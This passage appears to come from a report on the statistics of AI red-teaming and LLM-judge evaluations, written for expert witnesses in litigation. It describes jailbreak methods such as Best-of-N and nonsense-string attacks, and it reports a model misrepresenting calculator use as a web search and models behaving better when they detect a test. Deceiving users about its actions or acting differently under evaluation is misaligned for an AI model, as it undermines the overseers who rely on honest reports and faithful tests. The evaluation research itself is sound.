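Kaur therefore counts the whole campaign as one trial. A second trial means starting again with a different person, or at least a different random starting point, and no shared notes. After one failed campaign, the 95% upper limit on the rate at which such campaigns succeed is 95%, because a team that succeeds 19 times in 20 would still fail 5% of the time. It would take 59 failed campaigns to bring the limit below 5%. Kaur thinks the most likely way to misuse the method in the evaluator's favour is to count each message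 as a separate trial.

Few developers will pay for 59 campaigns, but a single failed search can still be good evidence if the team is good at telling dangerous models from acceptable ones. To measure this, the team must test its methods on a positive control, a model known to have the capability, and a negative control, a model known to lack it. The team's success rates on the two controls then replace p1 and p0 in the likelihood ratio formula. The rates below are invented.

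| Success rate on dangerous models | Success rate on acceptable models | Failed campaigns | Odds of danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 1 | × 0.11 |
| 90% | 85% | 5 | × 0.13 |
| 90% | 90% | Any number | × 1 |

If dangerous models fail on 0.1% of prompts and safe ones on 0.05%, one failed campaign by the first team reduces the odds that a model is dangerous as much as about 4,400 prompts that produce no failure. The third team gets past the defences of dangerous and safe models equally often, so its failure provides no information about which kind it faced. All three teams would have an attack success rate of 90% if it were measured only on dangerous models.

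According to Kaur, laboratories routinely build positive controls but almost never report how often their testers succeed on them. Even a reported rate can be too optimistic, because the model under test may behave better when it detects a test while the control does not. In that case, a failed search is weaker evidence than the formula suggests.

For ordinary prompts, too, the rate depends on whether one counts prompts or responses. Kaur's example is Anthropic's 2023 model card for Claude 2. Testers gave the model 328 prompts, drew five responses to each, and reported four cases in which it gave a response more harmful than a standard refusal. Four prompts in 328 is 1.2%, with a 95% interval of 0.33% to 3.09%. But users receive individual responses, and the card does not give the number of harmful ones among the 1,640 drawn. If a prompt counted as a case when at least one of its five responses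 was harmful, between 4 and 20 responses were harmful, or 0.24% to 1.2%. An expert could testify that about 1 prompt in 80 led to a harmful response, but could not give the same rate for responses.

### One failure

The likelihood ratios above measure how strongly the number of failures favors one failure rate over another. A failure is also evidence that the model can produce the output at all, and the strength of that evidence depends on how often the red team is mistaken. If the team's procedure would produce a mistaken finding for only 1% of models incapable of the output, a reproduced finding multiplies the odds that the model is capable by about 100. A clean result barely changes those odds, because a capable model that rarely produces the output would probably have passed too.

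Kaur calls it invalid to compare numbers like the 100 for a failure and the 0.77 for a clean result, because one concerns whether the model can ever do something and the other concerns how often it does. A plaintiff's expert might be tempted to use this comparison to tell the jury that a failure is far stronger evidence than a pass.

One failure is very weak evidence of how often a model fails. If testers planned 520 independent tries and saw one failure, the 95% confidence interval for the failure rate runs from roughly 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 94. If they had instead planned to stop at the first failure, and it came on the 520th try, the highest rate in the interval would be 1 in 141. The expert therefore needs to know why the testers stopped as well as how many tries they made.

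The other side must also be able to repeat the attack, so the team should keep the exact model version, the full conversation, the settings, the tools and safeguards in use, and the grader's instructions and decisions. It should also keep its failed attempts, since the court in *Concord* ordered the publishers to hand over theirs.

To reproduce a reported failure, an expert needs the exact prompt, not a close paraphrase. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, found that innocent rewordings could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. Even with the exact prompt, one repeat without the failure proves little, as Khurdi's results showed. If the model gives the harmful answer once in 1,000 tries, an expert needs about 3,000 tries for a 95% chance of seeing it.

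### Stopping early

Red teams rarely fix the number of attempts in advance. They follow up whatever looks promising and stop when they have found enough or run out of time. This invalidates ordinary significance tests, because a tester who checks the result after every attempt and keeps going until it is significant will eventually find a "significant" problem even in a good model.

Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, avoid the problem by treating the audit as a series of bets. Suppose a developer claims that a model behaves acceptably at least 90% of the time on every sizeable group of inputs. The auditor starts with $1, picks a group that looks weak, and bets that the true figure there is 70%. Each failure multiplies the auditor's money by 0.3/0.1, or 3, and each acceptable answer multiplies it by 0.7/0.9, or about 0.78.

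If the true figure is exactly 90%, the auditor neither gains nor loses on average, and if it is higher, the auditor tends to lose. In either case, the chance of ever turning $1 into $20 is at most 1 in 20, no matter how the auditor chooses the next group or when the auditor stops. Four failures in nine answers would turn the $1 into about $23, so the auditor could stop and reject the developer's claim with a false alarm rate of at most 5%.

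Declaring a pass takes longer than declaring a failure. In Zhou and colleagues' framework, the auditor claims to have a strategy that will find a failing group within a set budget of tests, and a pass is evidence against that claim. They prove that before the budget runs out, no valid method has a better chance of correctly declaring a pass than its permitted rate of wrongly declaring one, because the auditor might still find a failing group on the next test. A plaintiff's expert can stop as soon as the evidence of failure is strong enough, but a developer's expert who wants to report a pass has to finish the planned search.

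A pass also depends on the auditor's skill. In simulations with science questions, Zhou and colleagues made a model worse at chemistry and had different auditors test it. An auditor who already knew where the weakness was could demonstrate it in 15 to 25 observations. Auditors who followed a fixed plan often passed the flawed model. Those passes were mathematically correct, since the auditors had failed to find anything, but the researchers warn that people could mistake them for proof that the model is sound. A pass can support that conclusion only if the auditor is certain to find any failing group in the long run.

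The method also worked on a real system that extracts social information from clinical notes. The system agreed with human readers 88% of the time overall, but as little as 58% of the time in some of its 28 categories. The adaptive auditor learned to concentrate on the categories with the lowest agreement.

These were not tests of dangerous capability. The failing groups had to make up at least 5% of all inputs, so a model that helps with a nerve agent once in 100,000 requests would be much harder to catch. The guarantee also assumes that the auditor draws inputs at random from within each chosen group, so it may not hold for a red-teamer who writes every attack by hand.

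### Estimating failures too rare to count

Models with nearly perfect scores can still fail at different rates. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) estimated failure rates that differed by a factor of up to 2.4 among models with more than 99.9% accuracy. Counting failures this rare takes a great many trials, so several groups have looked for ways to estimate failure rates from fewer.

Angell and colleagues showed how much a single try can miss by giving five small open models 313 harmful requests with no attempt to disguise them. Llama-3.1-8B's single most likely response was harmful for 1.6% of the requests. When they randomly sampled 10,000 responses to each request, at least one was harmful for 74% of the requests. Part of that increase could be false alarms, because a language model graded the responses. A grader that wrongly flagged 1 in 10,000 harmless responses would flag at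 least one response to 63% of the requests even if every response were harmless.

They used importance sampling to avoid drawing 10,000 responses every time. They altered the model's internal activity to make the model less safe, collected harmful responses from the altered version, and corrected for the alteration. If the altered version was 1,000 times as likely as the original to give a particular harmful response, that response counted as one thousandth of a failure. With 500 samples, they could estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000.

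Reichherzer and colleagues estimate rare failure rates by reversing the change that safety training made to a model and exaggerating the reversal until failures become common. They measure how often the altered model fails and extrapolate back to the real model. With up to about 1,000 labelled runs, the method worked for failure rates down to about 1 in 100,000, for which direct counting can take hundreds of thousands of runs. In 41 comparisons with direct measurement, 37 estimates (about 90%) were within a factor of three. An expert could give a court that error rate, but only for small open models and failures like those in the study.

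A plaintiff's expert may be unable to use either method. The first requires the model's weights (the numbers that training produces), and the second requires the model's full word probabilities before and after safety training. For a commercial model, only the developer has these.

Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) point out in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* that automated red teaming can't show how common failures are, because it concentrates on prompts that cause them. Their own method, which needs only prompts and responses, works in stages. It estimates how often random prompts produce fairly extreme behaviour, then how often prompts of that kind produce something more extreme, and multiplies the results. They applied it to GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, but only to measure excessively long answers. They warn against reading the probabilities as rates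 in real use, because their prompts come from an artificial distribution.

A developer may also want to forecast what will happen when far more people use the model. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, measured how likely each of several hundred prompts was to draw out a harmful response. They then fitted a line to the ten highest values and extended it to predict the risk from the single worst prompt in a larger set. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time for misuse forecasts that used 900 prompts to predict the risk at 90,000. It was too low 34% of the time.

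A developer deciding where to look next may be able to tolerate an error of up to a factor of ten. The same error is harder to defend in court if the legal question depends on whether a failure is likely to happen once or ten times. Most of the misuse forecasts also estimated the probability of only one particular harmful sentence or keyword, and all of them assumed that future prompts would resemble the test prompts. That assumption would be false if attackers learned from their failures.

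OpenAI made the most direct check on such forecasts by comparing its predictions with what happened after release. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, took real ChatGPT conversations with an earlier model, removed its last reply, and had the new model write a replacement. They used the rate of misbehaviour in these replies to predict the rate after release.

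In OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), researchers fixed their predictions for 20 kinds of misbehaviour by GPT-5.4 before looking at the results. The typical (median) error across several releases was a factor of 1.5, but the largest error for GPT-5.4 was a factor of 21. The researchers predicted that the model would use its web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search in 1.7 of every 100,000 replies, and the measured rate was 35.2 per 100,000.

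When the rate of disallowed content changed by at least half, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change 92% of the time, compared with 54% for OpenAI's usual test on difficult prompts. But for GPT-5.4, the simulation was no more accurate overall than assuming that the previous model's rates would continue. An expert who relied on the simulation would have to explain what it added to that assumption.

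OpenAI does not expect the method to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages, and still relies on red teaming for rare and severe harms. In the comparison with real use, the same language model graded the replies from before and after release. Any mistake it made consistently would appear in both rates, so the forecast could look accurate even if both rates were wrong.

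## How often are human and AI graders wrong?

To count a grader's mistakes, researchers need to know the right answers. For most harmful or expert-level outputs, only people can supply them, so researchers compare an LLM judge with human graders and count each disagreement as the judge's mistake. This count is unreliable when the human graders are wrong, and experts often disagree with one another.

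### How far experts agree

The simplest measure of agreement is the share of outputs that two graders put in the same category, but this share can be high by chance. Suppose two experts read the same 100 answers and each marks 10 as harmful. They agree that 5 are harmful and 85 are harmless, so they agree on 90%. Two people who each picked 10 answers at random would agree on about 82%, because both would call most answers harmless (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82). Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

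kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. The two experts' kappa is (0.90 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82), or 0.44. This score is fair because they agreed on only 5 of the 15 answers that at least one of them marked as harmful. If each had marked half the answers as harmful, the same 90% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.80.

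In real evaluations, high percentage agreement can come with either a high or a low kappa. In *A Blind Spot in Alignment* (Quan, Hao and colleagues, 2026), two people sorted 200 model responses into refusals and compliance. Nearly half were refusals, and the two people agreed on 90.5% of the responses, giving a kappa of 0.81. In *MHSafeEval* (2026), which tests chatbots acting as mental health counsellors, an LLM judge agreed with experts on 78% to 87% of responses, but kappa was only 0.33 to 0.39. An expert witness who quoted only the percentages would make this grader sound much better than it was.

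Kappa can also make a grader look worse than it is. In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026) asked LLM judges whether answers to requests for advice were refusals, then repeated the question with the answers translated into other languages. One judge gave matching verdicts 99.89% of the time but scored 0.00 on a statistic closely related to kappa. Almost none of the answers were refusals, so chance alone would have produced nearly perfect agreement. The underlying counts are more useful to a court than either figure.

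Experts agree more on some questions than on others. In *An Evaluation of the Semantic Understanding Capabilities of Large Language Models* (2026), two experts graded 192 analyses of web attacks. Their weighted kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and gives partial credit for near misses, was 0.80 for whether the model had identified the attack's purpose but 0.24 for whether its reasoning was complete. In *React-to-Me*, ten biologists scored answers to molecular biology questions without knowing which system had written them. Their intraclass correlation, an agreement measure for numerical scores on which 1 is perfect, was between −0.05 and 0.18, so their scores barely agreed. In *LLM-as-a-judge for infection prevention and control and antimicrobial resistance impact*, three experts rated AI-written messages about infection control and reached a median of 0.62 on another chance-corrected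 measure. The paper treats their ratings as a practical reference rather than the truth.

Experts who rank outputs similarly may still differ in how strictly they score them. For *FUSE* (2026), a framework for testing dangerous capabilities, three specialists in chemical and biological safety scored 50 responses for harm. Their scores agreed well overall (an intraclass correlation of 0.85), but their averages were 46.1, 43.7 and 36.3 out of 100. If a developer had set its danger threshold at an average of 40, the responses would have exceeded it on two experts' scores but not on the third's.

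Agreement can give a rough idea of an error rate, but none of these figures is itself an error rate. If two equally accurate graders make mistakes independently, 90.5% agreement means each is right 95% of the time. If both misunderstand the marking scheme in the same way, they can agree just as often while making far more mistakes.

An LLM judge can agree with experts' verdicts more closely than the experts agree with each other, although *FUSE* treats the experts' agreement as a ceiling. Quan and colleagues had two human graders settle their disagreements by discussion, and OpenAI's GPT-4o matched the resulting verdicts with a kappa of 0.88, higher than the 0.81 between the two people. Discussion probably removed some of each person's mistakes, so evaluators who want a better standard to measure against should have several experts grade the same outputs and resolve their differences.

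### What grader errors do to a rate

A grader's sensitivity is the share of truly harmful outputs that it marks as harmful, and its specificity is the share of harmless outputs that it marks as harmless. Together with the true rate of harm, they determine the rate that evaluators will report on average:

reported rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Suppose 2% of a model's outputs are harmful, and the grader has a sensitivity and specificity of 90%. Of 10,000 outputs, 200 are harmful, and the grader catches 180 of them. It also flags 980 of the 9,800 harmless ones. The evaluators therefore report a rate of 11.6%, nearly six times the true rate, and about 84% of the flagged outputs are false alarms. The next table applies the same grader to different models.

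| True rate | Reported rate | False alarms among flagged outputs |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | 100% |
| 2% | 11.6% | 84% |
| 10% | 18% | 50% |
| 50% | 50% | 10% |
| 90% | 82% | 1% |

The grader's errors make the model look more dangerous than it is when success is rare, and less capable than it is when success is common. For rare harms, the reported rate depends mostly on specificity. Raising specificity to 99.9% would lower the reported rate in the second row to 1.9%, while perfect sensitivity with the old specificity would leave it at 11.8%. A larger test would not bring the reported 11.6% any closer to the true rate of 2%.

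Anyone who knows the grader's sensitivity and specificity can turn the formula round and recover the true rate:

true rate = (reported rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For the grader above, the corrected rate is (0.116 + 0.9 − 1)/(0.9 + 0.9 − 1), or 2%. Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) applies it to LLM judges and adds a confidence interval.

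The correction requires the LLM judge's sensitivity and specificity to add up to more than 1, because otherwise the judge does no better than guessing. Evaluators must estimate both rates from a calibration set, a sample of outputs that humans and the judge have each graded. The human labels must be correct, and the judge must make mistakes at the same rates on the test outputs as on the calibration set.

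A small calibration set can leave the true rate of harmful output very uncertain. Say experts label 100 harmful and 100 harmless outputs, and the LLM judge gets 90 of each right. If it then flags 11.6% of 10,000 new outputs, Lee and colleagues' method gives an interval of 0% to about 8% for the true rate. A plaintiff's expert relying on the 11.6% figure could no longer rule out that the model never produces harmful output. Most of the uncertainty comes from the 100 harmless examples, because they are used to estimate the judge's specificity and nearly all the new outputs are harmless. With 2,000 harmless examples and the same specificity, the interval would run from about 0.2% to 3.8%. Adding harmful examples would hardly narrow it. Lee and colleagues therefore recommend labelling a small pilot sample first and using it to decide which kind of example to collect.

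The correction divides by sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, which is known as Youden's J. J is 0.8 for the grader above, 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one that guesses. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that the correction performs poorly when J is small. Any calibration error is also divided by J. For a rare harm and a J of 0.1, overestimating the specificity by one percentage point would shift the corrected rate by about 10 points.

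### When the grader is fairer to one model than another

Lawyers may want to compare models, for example to argue that a rival's product shows how much safer the defendant's could have been. It seems reasonable to assume that the same grader makes the same mistakes on both and that these cancel out. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which they do not. Two systems have the same true attack success rate, 50%, and the grader is 80% accurate on each, yet it scores one at 46% and the other at 60%. Those figures imply the following error rates:

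| | First system | Second system |
|---|---|---|
| True success rate | 50% | 50% |
| Grader's sensitivity | 76% | 90% |
| Grader's specificity | 84% | 70% |
| Grader's accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| Reported success rate | 46% | 60% |

The 14-point gap comes entirely from the grader. The comparison would be worthless even if an expert truthfully told the court that the grader was 80% accurate on both systems.

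The example is invented, but graders do make more mistakes with some models than with others. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a team who noticed that their two graders, a set of rules and GPT-4, often mistook Claude 2.1's particular way of answering safely for harm. The same graders rarely made that mistake with other models. Error rates can also depend on the attack method. Some attacks add strings of nonsense characters to a request, and a confused model may give a harmless reply that a grader mistakes for compliance.

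Fiedler measured such differences on MMLU-Pro, a set of exam questions with known answers. He had two LLM judges grade the answers of two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. In biology, one judge had a J of 0.38 on Qwen's answers but only 0.09 on Gemma's, with a 95% interval that included zero. Evaluators can save money by measuring a grader's error rates on one model's answers and using them to correct both models' scores. When Fiedler tried this, one comparison favoured the weaker model with high confidence. The corrections worked better in maths, where the grader's error rates differed less between the two models.

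In one of his simulations, correcting with shared error rates gave a worse answer than not correcting at all. A different method did better. It starts from the success rate in the human-labelled sample and uses the LLM judge only to adjust it, but it needs new human labels for each model. Lee and colleagues found that methods of this kind can go wrong if the labelled sample contains a different mix of outputs from the test. Their own method tolerates that difference as long as the grader's error rates stay the same. In litigation over two particular models, the parties can afford to label outputs from each and would be wise to do so.

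### The coin-flip study

The most damaging evidence against LLM judges comes from *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026). The study used five attack methods to put 100 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard test set, to four open models with between 1 billion and 32 billion parameters. The simplest method sent each request unchanged, while another, Best-of-N, made up to 10,000 attempts at each request with small random alterations.

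An LLM judge called StrongREJECT first sorted the outputs, and people then labelled 6,642 of those it had flagged as harmful. They rated each one from 1 (a clear refusal) to 5 (full compliance) and counted 3 or more as harmful. The researchers checked 90 of the labels made by hired workers and agreed with 95% of them.

People found 1,437 of the outputs harmful and 5,205 harmless. The paper prints the percentages for these counts the wrong way round, as 78% harmful and 22% harmless. The counts fit the rest of the paper, which describes fewer outputs at each higher level of harm, so about 22% were harmful. More than three-quarters of StrongREJECT's flags in this sample were therefore false alarms. An expert who copied the printed percentages into a report would wrongly suggest that most of the flags were correct.

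The researchers then tested four other LLM judges on 2,746 outputs, chosen so that half were harmful for each pairing of model and attack. On average, the judges did only slightly better than guessing, which would have been right 50% of the time. Their accuracy also depended on which model had written the output. One judge, built for HarmBench itself, was 45% accurate on Llama-3.1-8B's answers to unaltered requests and up to 58% on those of a larger Gemma model.

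A badly placed cut-off could explain such results if the LLM judge still scored harmful outputs higher than harmless ones. To check, the researchers estimated how often a second LLM judge, JailJudge, would score a random harmful output above a random harmless one. Guessing would give 50%. For Llama-3.1-8B, the figure ranged from 48% to 64% depending on the attack, so changing the cut-off would not have made JailJudge reliable.

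The study included only outputs that StrongREJECT had already classified as harmful, so these figures do not show how often LLM judges err in general. It left out plain refusals, which any competent grader would get right, and harmful outputs that StrongREJECT had missed. Its false alarms therefore come from an unusually difficult set, and it cannot supply a general false reassurance rate. The labellers also judged whether the model had tried to comply, so instructions that would never work could count as harmful. A court that wanted to know whether the outputs were dangerous would need specialists to grade them again.

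The study shows how a grader's mistakes can make an attack appear to succeed. Best-of-N counts as successful if the grader flags any of its thousands of attempts, which gives the grader thousands of chances to raise a false alarm. The researchers corrected for this by multiplying each attack success rate by the share of flags that people had confirmed. After this correction, Best-of-N fell from the most successful attack to the least successful in one comparison. The correction ignores harmful outputs that the grader missed, so the corrected rates may be too low.

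One recommendation is to collect several flagged outputs for each request instead of stopping at the first. If 22% of flags are real successes and the errors are independent, five flags have about a 70% chance of including at least one real success. For a plaintiff who needs only one true finding, having an expert read the transcripts would be simpler.

Changing the grader can also change the result. In *Did the LLM Answer the Question?*, Davis, Emil-Popescu and Jana (2026) used different language models to grade the same attacks with the same instructions. The reported success rate for one attack ranged from 6% to 88%. In one example, an LLM judge counted an attack as a success even though the model, asked how to mine cryptocurrency secretly on other people's devices, had replied with advice on investigating a hacked wallet.

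Davis and colleagues reduced the range from 82 points to 12 by changing the grader's task. Their grader receives only the response, infers the request it would answer, and checks whether the inferred request matches the original better than a set of decoys does. This avoids most false alarms but misses harmful answers that are too incomplete for the grader to infer the request. A defendant could fairly object to the 88%, and a plaintiff could object that the new method errs towards rating harmful answers as harmless.

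### Why other studies find good graders

Some LLM judges agree closely with people. In *IndicSafeEval* (2026), an LLM judge labelled responses in Hindi, Bengali and Marathi as safe or unsafe, and its agreement with native speakers had a kappa of 0.81 to 0.84. In their biosecurity study, Quan and colleagues calculated how much the grader's mistakes affected the final result.

Thirty-two models received 631 requests to design toxic proteins. An LLM judge decided whether each response was a refusal, and its agreement with human verdicts had a kappa of 0.80. Specialised software then checked whether the response contained a plausible protein and whether that protein was likely to be toxic. A response counted towards a model's final score only if it passed every stage. Gemini-3-Flash had the highest score, 50.7%.

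The researchers then simulated the grader's mistakes 10,000 times, using the error rates they had measured on the 200 labelled responses. The final scores moved by at most 1.5 points, because the later stages catch one of the two kinds of mistake. If the LLM judge mistakes a refusal for compliance, the software finds no protein in the text and discards the response. A mistake can affect the final score only when the judge rejects a response that did comply.

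That 1.5 points may be too low for some models, because the simulation used one set of error rates for all 32. In the labelled sample, the LLM judge misclassified 12.3% of compliant responses as refusals, yet it reported no refusals for ten of the models. These errors must therefore have been concentrated in the other models, and an expert testifying about one of those would need the judge's error rates on that model's responses.

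The good results and the coin-flip results are compatible because the studies used different samples and asked different questions. Quan and colleagues sampled from all responses, including obvious refusals, and asked only whether the model had refused. The coin-flip study kept only outputs that had already triggered one LLM judge and asked how harmful they were. Attacks had garbled many of those outputs. Suppose 5% of outputs are hard to judge, and a grader guesses on those but gets 99% of the rest right. It will be about 97% accurate overall and 50% accurate on the hard ones. If an attack produces mainly hard outputs, the grader's overall accuracy will fall well below 97%.

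In the same study, Quan and colleagues also asked LLM judges to find the harmful protein sequences directly. The best judge detected only 17.5% of those that the software had flagged. An LLM judge that can reliably tell a refusal from an answer may still be poor at judging whether the answer is dangerous.

Reliability also varies by subject. Vishnubhotla and colleagues found six LLM judges more reliable on violent content than on advice in regulated fields such as finance, where one judge called most answers unsafe on the grounds that a chatbot should not give such advice at all. *Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026), a study from the research organisation RAND, tested four LLM judges on safety, persuasion, misuse and agent tasks. No judge was reliable on all four kinds of task, and changes in formatting, wording or length could affect accuracy.

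Some published checks of a grader are too weak to support any of these conclusions. *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026) reports that people marked 136 of 300 responses as unsafe and GPT-4o marked 150, and describes these results as closely consistent. But the same totals could result from disagreement on as few as 14 responses or as many as 286. Opposing counsel should ask for both verdicts on each response.

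### Graders that favour their own kind

LLM judges are also biased. *LLM judges on trial*, an article by the UK AI Security Institute, explains that they tend to give higher grades to models from their own family and may also favour longer answers or certain writing styles. In a capability test, favouritism towards a family would make its models look more capable and could cause a false alarm. If the judge were grading how safe the answers were, it could hide a danger.

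The web-attack evaluation had this problem, because its grader, DeepSeek V4 Pro, was also one of the models under test. The researchers added a second grader from a different company. DeepSeek's average total score was close to the experts' (4.72 against 4.81), but its kappa with them on individual criteria was only 0.18 to 0.35. The researchers therefore used its scores only to compare models, as *FUSE* did. This is a sensible precaution against a grader that is equally harsh on every model, but not against one that is harsher on some than on others.

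Dubois, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *Skewed Score*, describe the Institute's statistical method for finding such biases. In simplified form, it treats each grade as a sum:

grade = average + grader's leniency + model's quality + grader's extra leniency towards that model

A regression estimates all the terms at once from grades that several graders have given to several models. If an LLM judge gives every model two points more than a human expert would, the difference appears in the second term. If it gives extra points only to models from its own family, the difference appears in the last term. Further terms can capture a preference for long answers or disagreements about particular questions. The method also gives an uncertainty range for each term and, unlike kappa, helps separate consistent bias from random disagreement.

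An expert could use this to answer a claim that the grader was biased, provided people had graded enough of the same outputs. Dubois and colleagues illustrate the method with simulated data, so their examples do not show how biased real LLM judges are. The expert would also need to know which model did the grading. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a proposed standard for reporting chemical and biological evaluations, would require developers to name the grading model and, for full marks, to say whether they had modified it.

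### Does a jury of graders help?

If three graders are each right 80% of the time and make mistakes independently, a majority vote will be right about 90% of the time. But LLM judges seldom make mistakes independently. In *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026), three LLM judges assessed chatbot replies to users showing signs of psychosis. Their kappas with the human consensus were 0.56, 0.68 and 0.75, and their majority vote scored 0.74. Using the vote avoided the risk of relying on the worst judge, but it agreed with the human consensus no better than the best judge did.

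The coin-flip paper found stronger signs of shared mistakes. LLM judges with an overall accuracy of 51% to 59% were right only 17% to 30% of the time when all the other judges were wrong. For some requests, the judges agreed almost unanimously but were usually wrong. Expert testimony that four AI graders reached the same verdict is therefore much weaker evidence than four independent opinions would be.

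Disagreement between graders is more informative than agreement, because at least one of them must be wrong. *RAG-Safety-Bench* (2026) reports pairwise kappas of 0.47 to 0.66 among three automated safety graders, although the broad trends stayed similar when averaged over many outputs. An evaluator with a limited budget could have people read the outputs on which the graders disagree, plus a random sample of the rest to look for mistakes the graders share.

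### Checks that need no judgement

Some evaluations can avoid most of these grading errors by checking what happened instead of what the model wrote. Examples include the search for a secret string in a hacking test and Khurdi's comparison of databases. These checks give the same answer every time, and the other side can inspect the code. But they detect only what their author thought to look for, so an agent that copied confidential records without changing them would pass a check that detects only changes.

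A common, simple grading rule searches for phrases such as "I'm sorry" and treats any response without them as compliance. When Quan and colleagues tried this on their labelled responses, it missed 41 of the 94 refusals, far more than either of the language models they tested. A model that refuses politely without using those phrases would look dangerous under this rule.

For proteins, researchers can measure a grader's errors almost as directly as in a firearms study, because laboratories have already identified many toxins. The software that Quan and colleagues used to predict toxicity recognised 588 of 631 known toxins (sensitivity 93.2%) and cleared 292 of 300 harmless proteins (specificity 97.3%). A court could use figures like these. Another program had a specificity of 99.0% but missed two-thirds of the toxins.

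But the 97.3% specificity holds only for real proteins. When given random sequences with the same lengths and amino acid makeup as toxins, the software labeled 57% of them toxic. The study avoided these false alarms because an earlier stage filtered out nearly all the random sequences as implausible. Anyone using the toxicity software alone on the output of a weak model, which may be close to random, could not rely on the published figure.

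The plausibility stage rejects proteins whose predicted shape has a confidence score below 42, and this choice of cut-off affects the result far more than the LLM judge's mistakes do. Raising it to 50, which some researchers treat as the minimum for a reliable prediction, would lower GPT-4o's final score from 25.2% to 4.8% and increase the share of known toxins that the stage rejects from 17% to 33%. A developer could defend the higher cut-off and a plaintiff the lower one, so an expert should report the score at both. Neither score shows that the proteins would be toxic in a living body, because nobody made them.

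## How much do prompt wording and faults in the test change the score?

The wording of a prompt can change the score even when the tasks, the model and the grader stay the same. Running the test again with the same prompt does not reveal this error. It also does not reveal faults in the tasks, such as a puzzle that nobody can solve or one whose answer the model can look up.

### Does wording really matter?

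Early evidence suggested that even the layout of a prompt could greatly change a model's score. In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) kept the questions the same and changed only details such as spacing, capital letters and punctuation. One Llama 2 model's accuracy varied by up to 76 percentage points. This is an extreme result from a small model that is now more than three years old, but a lawyer could use it to attack almost any AI evaluation.

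Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* that much of the apparent sensitivity to prompt wording came from the scoring, not the models. They tried 12 prompt templates on seven models and six sets of questions. Some common scoring programs accept an answer in only one form, so they can mark a correct answer wrong if, for example, a template leads the model to write out the second option in full instead of giving the letter B. When a language model judged the answers by their meaning, scores varied much less between templates.

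This explanation works for written questions but accounts for much less of what could go wrong with agents. In a hacking test, the agent either obtains the secret string or doesn't, so rigid matching could matter only if the agent found the string and submitted it in the wrong form. But the instructions can change what the agent does during its two hours, such as how long it persists with a failing idea or which machines it thinks it is allowed to access, and better scoring would not remove those differences.

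Rigid matching also cannot explain the large effect that Angell and colleagues found from innocent rewordings of harmful requests, because a language model graded the answers. The models they tested were small and open, so an expert should not assume that the same holds for a leading commercial model. To find out, the evaluators would have to vary the wording in their own test.

### Using several wordings

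Jo and Wilson treat wording as a source of error in its own right. In simplified form, they write the score on a question as:

score = ability on the question + shift caused by the wording + random noise

Test builders usually write each question in only one way. The score then combines the model's ability with the effect of that wording, and the two can't be separated. Repeating the test with the same wording reduces only the random variation between runs. The remedy is to write several wordings of each question, treat them as a sample of all the wordings people might reasonably use, and report how much the scores vary across them. Statisticians call this treating wording as a random effect.

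Suppose evaluators write five versions of the instructions for 50 hacking tasks and run each task once with each version. The model scores 30%, 34%, 38%, 42% and 46%, with an average of 38% and a standard deviation of 6.3 points. If the developer's danger threshold were 40%, the model would score below it with three versions and above it with two. Evaluators who had written only one version would have reported one of these scores with no sign that the others were possible.

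Some of this spread would have appeared even with identical instructions. If half the variance lies within tasks, as in the earlier examples, run-to-run variation alone gives a standard deviation of about 4.9 points. Variances add, so the wording accounts for a variance of 6.3² − 4.9², or about 16, which is a standard deviation of 4 points. That estimate is uncertain, because five scores would spread at least this widely about 15% of the time even if wording made no difference. An expert would need more runs of each version to attribute the spread to wording. If the same five scores came from ten runs of every task, random variation could hardly explain them.

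Wording matters most in large tests, because adding tasks does not reduce the error from instructions that all the tasks share. The next table shows the standard error of the average score, using the 4 points from the example.

| Tasks | Wordings | Standard error if wording is ignored | Standard error with wording included |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 6.9 points | 8.0 points |
| 50 | 5 | 5.4 points | 5.7 points |
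| 500 | 1 | 2.2 points | 4.6 points |
| 500 | 5 | 1.7 points | 2.5 points |

With 500 tasks and one wording, the true standard error is more than twice the one the evaluators would report. They could not calculate the true figure from their own results, because testing a single wording gives no estimate of how much scores vary between wordings.

Jo and Wilson have to assume that the effects of natural rewordings average out to zero, since otherwise nobody could separate the effect of the wording from the difficulty of the question. Five versions by the same engineer may violate this assumption because they may all push the score in the same direction. If the dispute is about what a novice could get from a chatbot, the evaluators should collect instructions from novices.

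### The highest score or the average?

An expert who testifies that the model can solve 46% of the tasks may fairly rely on the best wording, because an attacker can also try several and keep the one that works. For a claim about typical use, the expert should instead give the 38% average and the spread, or weight the wordings by how often people use them.

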